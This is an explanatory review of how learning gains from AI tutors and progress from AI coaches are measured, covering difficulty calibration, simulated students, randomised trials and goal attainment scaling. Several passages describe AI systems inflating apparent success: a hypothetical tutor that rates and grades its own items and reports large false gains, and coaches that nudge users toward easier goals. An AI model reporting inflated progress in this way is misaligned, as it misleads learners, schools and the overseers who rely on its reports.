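The typical error on this exam was still, even at best, about 1.0 logits, compared with 1.16 for the simple features alone. That improvement is worth about 0.24 units of information, and one answer from a well-matched person of known ability provides 0.25. The models' predictions therefore added about as much information per question as one more human answer, but they were available before anyone had taken the exam.

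Predictions can be much more accurate when a developer already has many answers to similar questions. In *Synthetic Student Responses*, Hoyl (2026) trained a network on more than 250,000 student answers to mathematics questions to predict how students will respond. A language model supplied features of each question, such as the number of solution steps and the likely misconceptions. For questions the network had not seen, predicted and actual difficulty correlated at about 0.78. This accuracy may not hold when a tutor writes a new kind of question.

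### Simulated students

A model can also answer each item many times while playing students of different abilities. The developer grades these answers and uses them to calibrate the items, as if real students had given them. Acquaye and colleagues simulated classes of 300 on 631 questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US survey of what pupils know. When they asked models directly what share of pupils would succeed, the estimates were almost unrelated to the real results, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.14. The combined results of three models' simulated classes correlated with the real results at 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 in grades 4, 8 and 12. The three models were among the best performers on these same questions, so these correlations are probably slightly too high.

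The simulated pupils often made different mistakes from real ones. Their most common wrong answer matched the real pupils' on only about 31% to 47% of questions, while guessing would match on 20% to 25%.

Simulated answers can rank problems by difficulty almost perfectly and still put the difficulty values on the wrong scale. Zhou and colleagues simulated answers to 15 fraction problems that 536 middle-school students had also answered. In two of three conditions, they told the model which of five skills each simulated student had mastered. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with its reasoning mode on. A negative average error means the simulation made the problems seem too easy.

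| Simulated students | Rank correlation | Average error (logits) | Typical error (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill profiles | 0.24 | −5.96 | 6.31 |
| Skills assigned at random | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Skills as common as among real students | 0.90 | −0.38 | 0.90 |

Without profiles, the simulated students answered almost every item correctly. With profiles, their answers ranked the items well by difficulty, but the average error in the difficulty values depended on the mix of students. A developer who calibrated early items with one mix and later items with the other could shift the reported gain by 1.38 logits in either direction. The realistic mix came from real students' answers to the same test, and a developer with new items would not have those answers.

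Simulated students are more useful for finding items that need a closer look. Liu and colleagues had 17 models attempt 13 of the physics sets that their students had taken. The models flagged two of the three sets that were uneven for students, but also two that were not. Within sets, the correlation between the models' and the students' success rates ranged from −0.37 to 0.54. Matching real students in other aspects of behaviour does not show that simulated students find the same items hard. For example, *To Align Long, Plan Short* (Radmehr, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checked whether simulated students explored a physics game and a virtual pharmacy as real ones do.

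### Can a model judge what it finds easy?

Language models now solve most exam questions that learners struggle with. In Li and colleagues' medical data, more than 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions in the hardest third for people. Telling a model to act as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. If every simulated student gets two questions right, their answers cannot show which one is harder.

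Weaker models sometimes simulate students better. In Acquaye and colleagues' experiment, Gemma 2 27B solved 74% of the questions when answering normally, and the results of its simulated twelfth-grade class had a correlation of 0.78 with real results. Qwen 2.5 32B solved 93%, but the correlation for its simulated class was only 0.51.

Solving an item and judging its difficulty are different tasks. A teacher who never makes mistakes with fractions can still know which ones pupils make. When Zhou and colleagues described each student's skills, Gemini 3.0 Flash ranked the items better with reasoning (0.86) than without it (0.54). Claude Opus 5 is much more capable than a struggling student, yet its difficulty ratings were as good as those from Xiong and colleagues' best combination of smaller models.

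Strong models do not seem to base their difficulty ratings on which items they get wrong themselves. Li and colleagues found that, on average, a model rated an item it failed as harder than one it solved only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A strong model can roughly sort items by how hard people find them, but it needs data about the actual learners to place those items on a difficulty scale.

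### Ability and difficulty from a conversation

A tutor that teaches by conversation has no fixed set of items. It asks a question, gives a hint and then asks something simpler. *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) treats each of the tutor's questions as an item and estimates student ability and question difficulty together.

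Their software gives a language model the conversation so far and compares the model's scores for "GOOD" and "BAD" as one-word descriptions of the student's ability. The difference is the ability estimate, θ. A second prompt adds the tutor's next question, and the software compares the scores for "HARD" and "EASY" to get the question's difficulty. A formula like the Rasch model converts the difference between ability and difficulty into a chance of success, and training adjusts the language model until these chances fit the students' recorded results.

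On 393 real mathematics dialogues outside the training data, the method gave right answers a higher predicted chance of being correct than wrong ones 65.3% of the time. The best earlier method, which did not model difficulty separately, did so 64.9% of the time. The estimated difficulty of each skill correlated at 0.37 with the share of wrong answers.

This accuracy is modest. Even perfect accuracy would not show that the student had learned, because both estimates are based on the conversation so far and can rise together without changing any prediction.

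Huang and colleagues analyse one dialogue in which a student's estimated ability rises from 0.224 to 0.628 although the student gets four of five questions wrong. They interpret this as gradual learning under the tutor's guidance. The student may have learned something, but the rising estimate is not evidence of it. To show learning, the student would have to solve a similar problem alone afterwards, and the study included no such test.

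### An error of 0.3 logits

Suppose a tutor tests its users in January and March. It correctly rates the January items at 0. The March items have a true difficulty of 1, but the tutor rates them at 1.3. A user with an ability of 0 who learns nothing has log-odds of success of −1 in March. The tutor adds 1.3 and reports an ability of 0.3. A user who really gained one logit has log-odds of 0, and the tutor reports 1.3. Both gains are 0.3 logits too high, as they would be for any other user:

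reported gain = true gain + error in later difficulties − error in earlier difficulties

Averaging over more users reduces random error but leaves this error unchanged. The table shows what the tutor would typically report if nobody had learned anything and each user's measured gain had a standard error of 1.02 logits, as in the earlier example with ten items per test.

| Users | Average reported gain | 95% range |
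|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | −1.70 to 2.30 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.28 to 0.32 |

The false gain can't be distinguished from noise with one user, but with 10,000 users it looks like a precise and highly significant result. The false gain is also about twice the 0.14 logits that the StudyGo experiment found within a practice set.

More items help only if the errors in their difficulty values are independent. With a typical error of 1.0 logits per item, using ten different items at each test would add an error of about 0.45 logits to the measured gain, and using 100 would add about 0.14. But if the model overrates all long word problems, and the later items are all long word problems, adding more of them won't reduce that error.

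A randomised comparison of two tutors removes the error only if both groups take the same items, not if each tutor writes its own items and rates their difficulty.

### When one system does everything

The problem is hardest to notice when one system writes the items, rates them, grades the answers and reports the gain. Suppose that each week the system tries to write items 0.5 logits harder than the previous week's and labels them that way, but the items are no harder. A student who learns nothing still gets 75% right. Because the labels have risen, the system raises its estimate of the student's ability by 0.5 logits a week and reports a gain of five logits after ten weeks. Its predictions of the student's results stay accurate throughout, so they don't reveal the error.

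Grading by the same system can add errors. In one of Liu and colleagues' physics problems, a boat coasts into a net, and the model they examined left out the water's continued drag on the boat while the net stretches. If that model had also written the answer key, it would have marked students wrong for including the drag. A grader that became more lenient over time would make students appear to improve more than they had. Having a second model check the difficulty ratings is of limited help, since Li and colleagues found that models agreed more with each other than with results from people. These errors can occur even if training never rewarded the system for reporting larger gains.

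Answers from people who don't use the tutor can expose the error. A developer could draw early and late items at random from everything the tutor has written and give them to these people in one mixed test. If 200 people each answered ten early and ten late items and got about half of them right, the developer would know the average difference in difficulty to within roughly 0.15 logits, which is enough to detect an error of 0.3. No item would need many answers, because the developer would compare only the two averages.

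## Does better performance with AI help show that the user has learned?

Accurate difficulty values are not enough to measure learning if users answer with help. A student who solves eight of ten equations with hints might solve eight, three, or none without them.

### Help works like an easier question

The Rasch model can represent help with one more number, h, the amount in logits by which the help raises the log-odds of success:

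P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + h − b)))

Adding h to the learner's ability has the same effect as subtracting it from the item's difficulty. A learner with an ability of 0 has a 27% chance of solving an item of difficulty 1. A hint worth two logits raises that to 73%, the same chance the learner would have without help on an item of difficulty −1.

Practice results depend only on θ + h − b. If success on items of difficulty 1 rises from 27% to 73%, then θ + h has risen by two logits, but we can't tell from these results how much of the rise was learning. The learner may even have got worse, if h rose by more than two logits.

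| | Ability | Help | Success in practice | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 27% | 27% |
| Later, if the learner improved | 2 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Later, if only the help increased | 0 | 2 | 73% | 27% |
| Later, if the learner got worse and the help increased | −1 | 3 | 73% | 12% |

Students can also learn without their practice results improving. Good tutors give less help as a student improves, and if the benefit of hints falls by one logit for every logit the student gains in ability, practice results stay flat.

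The simplest solution is to test the learner without help, so that h is zero. Otherwise, h has to be estimated. A platform could offer a hint on a random half of its items and compare the log-odds of success on the two halves. Ordinary logs are not enough, because learners ask for hints on the items they find hardest, which can make hints look harmful. A single value of h is also crude, because a hint that helps a beginner may not help someone who already knows the method, and the estimate goes out of date whenever the company changes the tutor.

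Estimating h is of little use when the help effectively gives the answer. If help adds four logits and the learner's ability equals the task's difficulty, the learner succeeds 98% of the time. About 14 such answers then provide as much information about ability as one unaided answer, and a copied answer provides none.

A platform also cannot set h to zero by switching off its own hints, because users can open a chatbot in another window. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses millions of records from a commercial learning platform, comparing problems that a chatbot could do more or less easily, and work done with and without supervision. It concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they built. Records of unsupervised practice since late 2022 may therefore include a good deal of unlogged help.

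### Higher practice grades, lower exam grades

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reports a trial that measured the same students' performance with and without AI. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school took part in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised on assigned problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops.

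The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. Control classes had their notes and textbooks. "GPT Base" classes also had a ChatGPT-like chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4. "GPT Tutor" classes had the same model, but with instructions to give hints and withhold the full solution. These instructions also included the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes that teachers expected. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the control classes' average grades and the estimated differences from them, from which this table is calculated.

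| | Practice grade | Exam grade (no help) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than in the control classes and 127% higher with GPT Tutor, so a school choosing by practice grades would have ranked GPT Base above textbooks. On the exam, however, GPT Base students did 17% worse than the control group, and GPT Tutor students did about the same. If we treat grades as success rates, which is only roughly right, GPT Base students were about 0.6 logits ahead of the control group in practice and 0.26 logits behind on the exam.

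The size of the loss is uncertain. The 5.4-point gap has a 95% range of about 1 to 10 points, and a simpler preregistered comparison gave an estimate of 3.5 points. The result for GPT Tutor is compatible with anything from a three-point loss to a two-point gain.

Copying is the most likely reason for the loss. Students using GPT Base mostly pasted in the question or asked for the answer. When the researchers tested GPT Base on the problems, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Its mistakes lowered students' practice grades, but its faulty reasoning on a practice problem did not measurably lower their grades on the matching exam problem. If students had studied the faulty solutions, they would probably have repeated some of the errors on the exam.

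The trial used an older model. Current models would get far fewer of these problems wrong, so an unrestricted chatbot would probably raise practice grades by more than GPT Base did. The trial cannot show whether it would lower exam grades by more or by less, but students who copy answers without reading them learn no more when the answers are correct.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports the same reversal in a more recent set of experiments. In one condition, people worked on fraction problems with ChatGPT available for only some of them. AI help improved their results, but afterwards they did worse without it and gave up more readily. Their pay did not depend on right answers, so people with more at stake might have persisted longer.

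Ordinary chatbots don't always have this effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some could use ChatGPT or other AI tools and the rest could not. All the students then took two tests without AI. Those who'd had access to it for the essay scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test, straight afterwards (0.28 standard deviations), and 3.9 points higher on the second, a week later (0.21 standard deviations).

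Their essays also scored 0.34 standard deviations higher, but an AI detector flagged more of their text, so part of that advantage may have come from ChatGPT's writing. A week later, everyone wrote a second essay without help. Only this essay is evidence of learning, and the students who had used AI still scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on it.

How students used the chatbot may explain why this trial and the Turkish one disagree. Contractor and Reyes's students most often asked ChatGPT to explain concepts, while the GPT Base students mostly wanted answers. Among the AI users, those who had ChatGPT write for them submitted better first essays but had no advantage on the second. This comparison is weak because students chose how to use the tool, and only 9% of users, probably fewer than ten people, had it write for them.

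### The same tutor with different problems

Practice results can mislead even when all students have the same help. Chung, Zhang and colleagues ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools in 2025 (*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*). All students had the same lessons and chatbot, which withheld answers until they had made a real effort. A random half worked through a fixed sequence of problems, from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem based on the student's earlier attempts and an AI model's assessment of their conversations with the chatbot.

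Students took the final exam on paper, without digital devices, and outside graders marked it. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those given adaptive problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, with a 95% range of about 0.02 to 0.28. Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

None of the obvious practice measures would have revealed this benefit. Students could try each problem as often as they liked but had to solve it before moving on, so nearly every problem they finished counts as solved. The two groups completed almost the same number of problems. The share of correct attempts would probably have made the adaptive group look worse, because its problems were harder on average and its gains came partly from making more attempts.

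Suppose the fixed group has an ability of 0 and gets problems of difficulty −0.5. The adaptive group has learned more, so its ability is 0.2, but it gets problems of difficulty 0.1. The fixed group succeeds on 62% of attempts and the adaptive group on 52%. A company that chose the version with the higher success rate would drop the one that taught more. A shared exam avoids this problem because b is the same for everyone and h is zero.

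The adaptive group may have learned more mainly because it practised more. According to The Hechinger Report, it practised for about an hour per module, roughly twice as long as the fixed group. Chung and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to this extra engagement, though students who persist may also differ in other ways. They argue that harder problems alone do not explain the result, but their evidence comes from a pilot with 28 observations, which is too few to settle the question.

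The paper compares the gain with six to nine months of schooling. Chung told The Hechinger Report that this conversion was "not a perfect estimate", and it seems high for a five-month optional course. The students were volunteers, many of them highly motivated, and the analysis left out 277 of the 1,047 who took part, including those who dropped out. Because both groups had the chatbot, the trial cannot show whether the chatbot itself helped anyone learn.

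### AI tutors against other ways of learning

To find out whether a tutor helps, researchers need a group that learns without it, and the result depends heavily on what that group does instead. In OpenAI's trial of study mode, the guided version of ChatGPT, the control group used ordinary search and video sites. The trial found a gain in microeconomics but not in neuroscience. This difference may have little to do with the subjects, because technical problems cut into some neuroscience students' study time. Sessions lasted about 40 minutes, and OpenAI doubts that such short trials can show lasting learning.

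A Harvard physics trial set a harder standard by comparing an AI tutor with a well-designed class. Students did one lesson at home with the tutor and another in class, and half of them started with the tutor. According to KQED, both versions of each lesson used the same activities, and the tutor worked from feedback notes that physicist Greg Kestin had prepared for the class. Kestin and colleagues reported in 2025 that the median learning gain with AI was more than double the gain in class.

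The blog post *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2026) reanalyses their data and finds much smaller percentages. The original calculation subtracted one overall pre-test median, 2.75 points, from the median post-test scores of 4.5 with AI and 3.5 in class, giving gains of 1.75 and 0.75. Subtracting each student's own pre-test score instead gives median gains of 1.58 and 1.21, a difference of about 30%. A model that adjusts for pre-test scores predicts post-test scores about 20% higher with AI, or 16% higher if it includes only the 63% of students who did both lessons.

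The 20% and the "double" are closer than they look, because the first compares scores and the second compares gains. For a student who started at 2.75, the model predicts a score of 4.28 after the AI lesson and 3.60 after the class. The AI score is 19% higher, while the AI gain is 1.8 times as large (1.53 points against 0.85). The advantage of about 0.7 points is fairly robust, but the headline percentage depends mostly on whether one divides that advantage by the class score or the class gain.

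*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models with 2,383 students. Each student took a test, then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor, or watching unrelated videos, and then took a second test without help. Former writers of the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate study, wrote new questions modelled on it for both tests. The researchers randomized the order of the two tests so that a difference in their difficulty would not be mistaken for a change in ability.

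AI tutoring raised scores by 6.2 percentage points more than the videos did (95% range 4.1 to 8.2), or up to two extra right answers out of 27. This is good evidence that current models can teach something in an hour, but the control group did not study during that hour, so it does not show that AI tutoring teaches more than studying alone with a practice book for the same time.

Northcutt and colleagues also conclude that AI and human tutors were equivalent. The AI-tutored group averaged 0.6 points lower than the human-tutored group, with a 90% range from 2.2 lower to 1.0 higher. They had defined equivalence as a difference of less than 4.1 points, two-thirds of the benefit of AI tutoring. The result also meets a narrower definition, but AI tutoring could still be about a third less effective than human tutoring. They could not establish equivalence for the verbal questions alone.

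In the mathematics sessions, students who got more practice problems right with the AI also gained more on the unaided test. So practice results can tell us something about learning when everyone has similar help. But able or hard-working students may do well at both, and the Turkish trial shows that the relationship can reverse when students get different kinds of help.

The longest of these trials found the smallest effect. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed remedial mathematics students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Randomly chosen grades practised on the educational website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, while the others continued with their usual lessons and software. Over a school year, scores on the district's regular test rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more in the grades using Khan Academy.

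The AI may have contributed little to this gain. The typical student sent Khanmigo no messages on two-thirds of practice days, and the gains are similar to those from Khan Academy without Khanmigo. In a smaller experiment in the same district, AI help made students more accurate on the next question, but its effect on a short test a week later was small and too imprecisely estimated to distinguish from zero.

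Oreopoulos and Low also faced mastery attrition, because students left the remedial sessions once their scores improved. By the last term, 40% of the sample had left. The researchers kept these students in the analysis. Among those still attending, the students assigned to Khanmigo had started the term with noticeably lower scores than the control group, as one would expect if the programme had helped stronger students improve enough to leave.

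### How good were the final tests?

A final test is most convincing if students take it without AI, some time after the lessons, with questions that the tutor's developers did not write and that are equally hard for every group.

| Trial | Without AI? | When? | Who wrote it? | Equally hard for all groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Yes | Same session | Teachers, to match the practice problems | Yes, same exam |
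| Contractor and Reyes | Yes | Same session and a week later | The researchers | Yes, with topics assigned at random |
| Chung and colleagues | Yes | End of a five-month course | The course's own exam | Yes, same exam |
| OpenAI | Not stated | After a short study session | Not stated | Yes, same exams |
| Harvard physics trial | Not covered in the reanalysis | Straight after each lesson | Not covered in the reanalysis | Yes, both groups covered each lesson |
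| Northcutt and colleagues | Yes | Straight after an hour's tutoring | Former GRE writers | Yes, two forms swapped at random |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Yes | End of each term | NWEA, a testing company | Yes, adaptive test with a common scale |

The most common weakness is testing too soon. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the advantage in test scores, measured in percentage points, fell by nearly half within a week, so immediate tests may overstate how much people retain. Who wrote the test also matters. The Turkish exam covered the same concepts as the practice problems, which is fair to all three groups but does not show whether students could solve less familiar problems.

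The Tennessee test comes closest to meeting all four conditions, but that trial provides the least evidence about AI tutoring because students hardly used the tutor. The Taipei exam provides the best evidence of a benefit that lasts more than a week, but that evidence applies only to the choice of problems.

### Learners' own judgements

Asking users whether they learned would be much easier than testing them. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared students' own reports of learning with their test scores in introductory physics courses at Harvard. The study randomly divided 149 students into two groups for two classes, one on static equilibrium and one on fluids. Each group had one polished lecture and one active class, in which students tried the problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solution. Both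 formats used the same handouts and solutions.

After each class, students rated how much they had learned and then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. One researcher had written the tests from a list of learning objectives without seeing the teaching materials, and the instructors had not seen the tests. After the active classes, students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower.

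Students seem to have mistaken a smooth explanation for learning. In interviews, 15 of 17 called the active classes disjointed, and 14 described frustration or confusion. Students who rated the instructor as more effective also felt they had learned more, in both kinds of class. A chatbot that explains things fluently could create the same impression, though this experiment did not involve AI.

The Turkish students' judgements were also wrong. Those with GPT Base did worse on the exam than the control group but did not believe they had done worse or learned less. Those with GPT Tutor were more positive about their performance than the control group was about its own, although the two groups' grades were about the same. Programmers can similarly misjudge how AI affects their speed.

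But learners are sometimes right. Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had changed their test scores, or would have changed them if they had used it. Students who had used AI gave estimates close to the measured effect, while the others overestimated it. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt that they learned more in the active sessions, the opposite of the Harvard result. These students already had degrees and a year of medical school, which may have made them better judges of their own learning.

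In the Harvard classes, the error in students' ratings of their own learning depended on the teaching method, so choosing by ratings would have meant choosing the method that taught less. A company could use ratings to compare two versions of a tutor if everyone overrated their learning by the same amount, because the error would cancel.

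## How do coaching systems measure progress towards goals they help to set?

People come to a coach with different goals, such as finding a job, losing weight or sleeping better, and usually no single test covers them all, as an exam can for a tutor's students. Coaching systems therefore tend to report how many goals their users meet, or how much progress users think they have made. Both figures depend on how hard the goals were, and the coach often helps to choose them.

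### Easier goals

An easier goal raises the success rate just as an easier item does. If a coach persuades someone to aim for 6,000 steps a day instead of 8,000, that person is more likely to reach the goal, even if they walk no further than before. Calibrating a goal's difficulty is seldom possible, because a goal such as "get promoted by June" belongs to one person, and its difficulty depends partly on that person's circumstances.

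Goals also change during coaching. *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes a university student who told an AI coach that their goals were "kind of unrealistic". The coach answered that it was "totally normal to adjust goals". Adjusting a goal is often sensible, for instance when a runner has hurt a knee. But if the software keeps only the new goal, it can later record a success for a user who was about to miss the original one.

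Chatbots may lead people to choose easier goals even when they first set them. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026), Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues randomly assigned 543 people to set a personal goal with one of five chatbots. The simplest worked like a plain form, and the most elaborate used a language model to guide people, suggest examples and give feedback. The researchers expected this help to produce harder goals, since psychologists have found that people achieve more when their goals are specific and challenging. The goals became much more specific, but people rated their difficulty at 3.44 out of 5 with the most elaborate chatbot, compared with 3.75 with the simplest.

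A clear plan can make the same goal feel more manageable, so the goals themselves may not have been easier. No outside rater judged how difficult they were. The follow-up tests were only for the predicted increase, so they did not directly test this decrease.

### Goal attainment scaling

Clinicians have long needed to compare patients with different goals. In 1968, Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman introduced goal attainment scaling, which *Use of a Health Advocacy Model for Survivors of Interpersonal Violence* traces to mental health treatment. For each goal, the clinician and patient describe five possible results in advance. The expected result is level 0, better results are +1 and +2, and worse ones are −1 and −2. A formula then combines the levels that the patient reached into a single T score:

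T = 50 + 10Σwx / √((1 − ρ)Σw² + ρ(Σw)²)

Here x is the level reached on each goal, w is the goal's weight, and ρ is the assumed correlation between a person's results on different goals, usually 0.3. The square root is the standard deviation of the weighted total if the levels for each goal have a standard deviation of 1. T scores should therefore average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, but only "assuming that the goals are set without bias" (*Goal Attainment Scaling in Patients With Burning Mouth Syndrome*).

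Suppose someone has three goals, each with a weight of 1, and does one level better than expected on all of them. The square root is √(0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9), or 2.19, and the T score is 50 + 30/2.19, or 63.7. If the coach had set every goal one level harder, the same behaviour would only have met expectations.

| How hard the goals were | Level reached on each goal | T score |
|---|---|---|
| One level easier | +2 | 77.4 |
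| As first set | +1 | 63.7 |
| One level harder | 0 | 50 |

Some clinicians try to use the weights to account for difficulty. *Individualized Remotely Supervised Motor Activity Programs Promote Rehabilitation Goal Achievement* describes weights from 1 to 3 that reflect a goal's importance and how hard the rehabilitation team expects it to be. These weights make a hard goal count for more than an easy one in the same patient's score, but they can't correct the score when every goal is too easy. If all three weights rise from 1 to 3, the top and bottom of the fraction both triple and the T score stays the same.

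The score measures results against expectations, so it may be a poor measure of how much a coach helped. A coach who helps clients make great progress, and correctly expects it, will average the same 50 as a coach who achieves nothing and expects nothing. Some versions of the method prevent this by fixing −1 as the patient's starting point. *Transcutaneous vagus nerve stimulation (t-VNS)* used such a version for five adults with Prader-Willi syndrome, a genetic condition. All started at 36.3, and one who reached +1 on all three goals finished at 63.7. Someone still has to decide how much improvement moves a patient up a level.

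### Improvement without a coach

People often look for a coach after an unusually bad spell. Some of the causes are usually temporary, such as an illness or a deadline at work, so things tend to improve with or without help. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose the adults in a town average 6,000 steps a day, and their step counts in consecutive months have a correlation of 0.6. Some of them join a coaching programme after a month at 3,500 steps a day, which is 2,500 below average. If the overall average and spread stay the same, we would expect these people to be 0.6 × 2,500, or 1,500, below average the next month. They would then walk 4,500 steps a day, a gain of 1,000 without any coaching. If an app measured its effect by users' improvement since joining, it would wrongly include this whole gain.

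A randomised control group removes this error. If a random half of these people get the coach, both halves should gain about 1,000 steps from regression to the mean. If the coached half reaches 4,900 steps and the other half 4,500, the estimated effect of the coach is 400 steps, not 1,400.

Most of the improvement measured during coaching can occur without it. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* describes Alive-PD, a trial in which an algorithm set people weekly goals for diet, activity and weight. Over six months, HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, fell by 0.26 percentage points with the programme and by 0.18 with usual care, so more than two-thirds of the improvement would probably have happened without the programme. Regression to the mean is a likely reason, because people qualified for the trial through high blood sugar readings, but some may also have changed their habits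 after the diagnosis.

### When only one group sets goals with the AI

Random assignment does not make the two groups' goals equally hard. Suppose the coach in the walking example has no effect, so both groups reach 4,500 steps. The control group chose a goal of 5,000 steps on its own, while the AI persuaded its users that 4,500 was more realistic. Each level on the scale is 500 steps. With only one goal, the T score is 50 plus ten times the level reached.

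| | Control group | AI coach |
|---|---|---|
| Steps a day before | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Steps a day after | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Goal (level 0) | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| Level reached | −1 | 0 |
| T score | 40 | 50 |

The step counts correctly show no effect, but the T scores give the coach an advantage of a full standard deviation.

Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing the goals before assigning participants to groups. *Goal Attainment Among Older Adults With Ischemic Heart Disease* describes a trial of cardiac rehabilitation by mobile phone in which each participant chose a goal and defined its five levels with a trained coordinator before random assignment. But such a trial can't test how well a coach helps people choose goals, which may be much of a coach's value. If the goals have to differ, researchers can compare the groups on a measure that doesn't depend on the goals, such as step counts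 or body weight.

### Trials with self-rated progress

*Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy* (Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, 2022) tested Vici, a scripted chatbot that predates today's language models. The trial randomly assigned 268 students at a British business school to use Vici or to have no coach. All of them named two goals before assignment, which made it harder for Vici to influence the choice. But Vici then helped its users make their goals realistic, so they may have judged their progress against easier versions of those goals.

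The students rated their own success and the difficulty of each goal, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings. This gives more credit for harder goals, but the score can also rise without any progress if a student rates the same goal as more difficult. With one point for each 10% of success, a student halfway to a goal scores 20 if they rate its difficulty at 4 and 30 if they rate it at 6.

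Among the 148 students who completed every survey, the average score rose over ten months from 26.1 to 41.1 with Vici and from 27.2 to 35.0 without it. The rise without coaching was about half as large. The difference of about seven points may be Vici's effect, but the students knew whether they had a coach, which could have influenced their ratings.

Terblanche and colleagues also conclude that Vici was as effective as the human coaches in an earlier trial, because both coached groups finished at about 41. However, the control group in the human trial improved more than Vici's did. Students with human coaches gained 13.5 points and their control group gained 11.8, a difference of 1.7. Three months earlier, just after the human coaching ended, the difference was 6.1 points, about the same as Vici's at that stage.

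*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) reports a more recent trial of a career coach built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The trial randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set three goals with the AI, after a written questionnaire, or with no support. Two weeks later, the 323 who remained in the analysis rated their progress on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings were 3.45 with the AI, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 without support. Chance would not easily explain the AI's advantage over no support, but it could easily explain the advantage over the questionnaire.

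In this trial, people set their goals after being assigned to a group, and only they rated how difficult the goals were. Their ratings did not differ reliably between groups, but the kinds of goals they set did. Although everyone had been asked for career goals, 40% of those set with the AI concerned other things, such as fitness or saving money, compared with 13% in the group without support. It may be easier to make progress in two weeks on going to the gym than on getting promoted. However, AI users with at least one non-career goal reported no more progress than those with only career goals. AI users also set more specific goals, which could have made it harder for them to overstate their progress.

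Users of the AI felt more accountable for their goals than people in either of the other groups. This could have made them work harder or made them reluctant to admit they had done little. Self-ratings cannot distinguish between the two, which would matter even more if a company used such ratings to train its coach.

### Trials with other outcomes

*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) measured both what people did and whether they completed their plans. For four weeks, 54 people used an exercise app either with or without an AI coach. The coach helped users make weekly plans, suggested changes if a plan looked too ambitious, and offered simpler activities to people who had fallen short. Users with the coach completed 87% of their planned activity, compared with 83% for those who planned alone.

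Participants' watches showed no such advantage. The coached group's daily steps rose by an estimated 692 fewer than the comparison group's, with a 95% range from 1,539 fewer to 155 more. The trial was too small to show that the coach reduced walking, and step counts don't capture the strength and stretching exercises that coached users planned more often. But exercise minutes and calories burned showed no advantage either. One user complained that the AI was "talking me out of doing the work", although others liked its gentle approach. Coached users' satisfaction with their own activity rose more, so a survey alone would have favoured the coach.

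People in the trial walked about 1,680 more steps a day than in the three months before it. The increase can't all be attributed to the app, because every participant had it and the trial took place in May and June, when warmer weather may have encouraged walking.

Wellbeing trials often avoid the problem of goal difficulty by giving everyone the same questionnaires. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that gave a random half of 486 American students an AI wellbeing app called Flourish for six weeks, while the rest waited. Students with the app reported slightly more positive feelings and a stronger sense of belonging, but no detectable change in depression, anxiety or stress. Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster among students with the app. The students knew which group they were in, and two of the researchers work for the company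 that makes Flourish.

People may not benefit from following an AI's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a personal problem or their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed its advice, but their wellbeing was no better than that of people who had talked about hobbies. A coaching system that counted completed suggestions would have recorded a success for most of the people who had discussed a problem.

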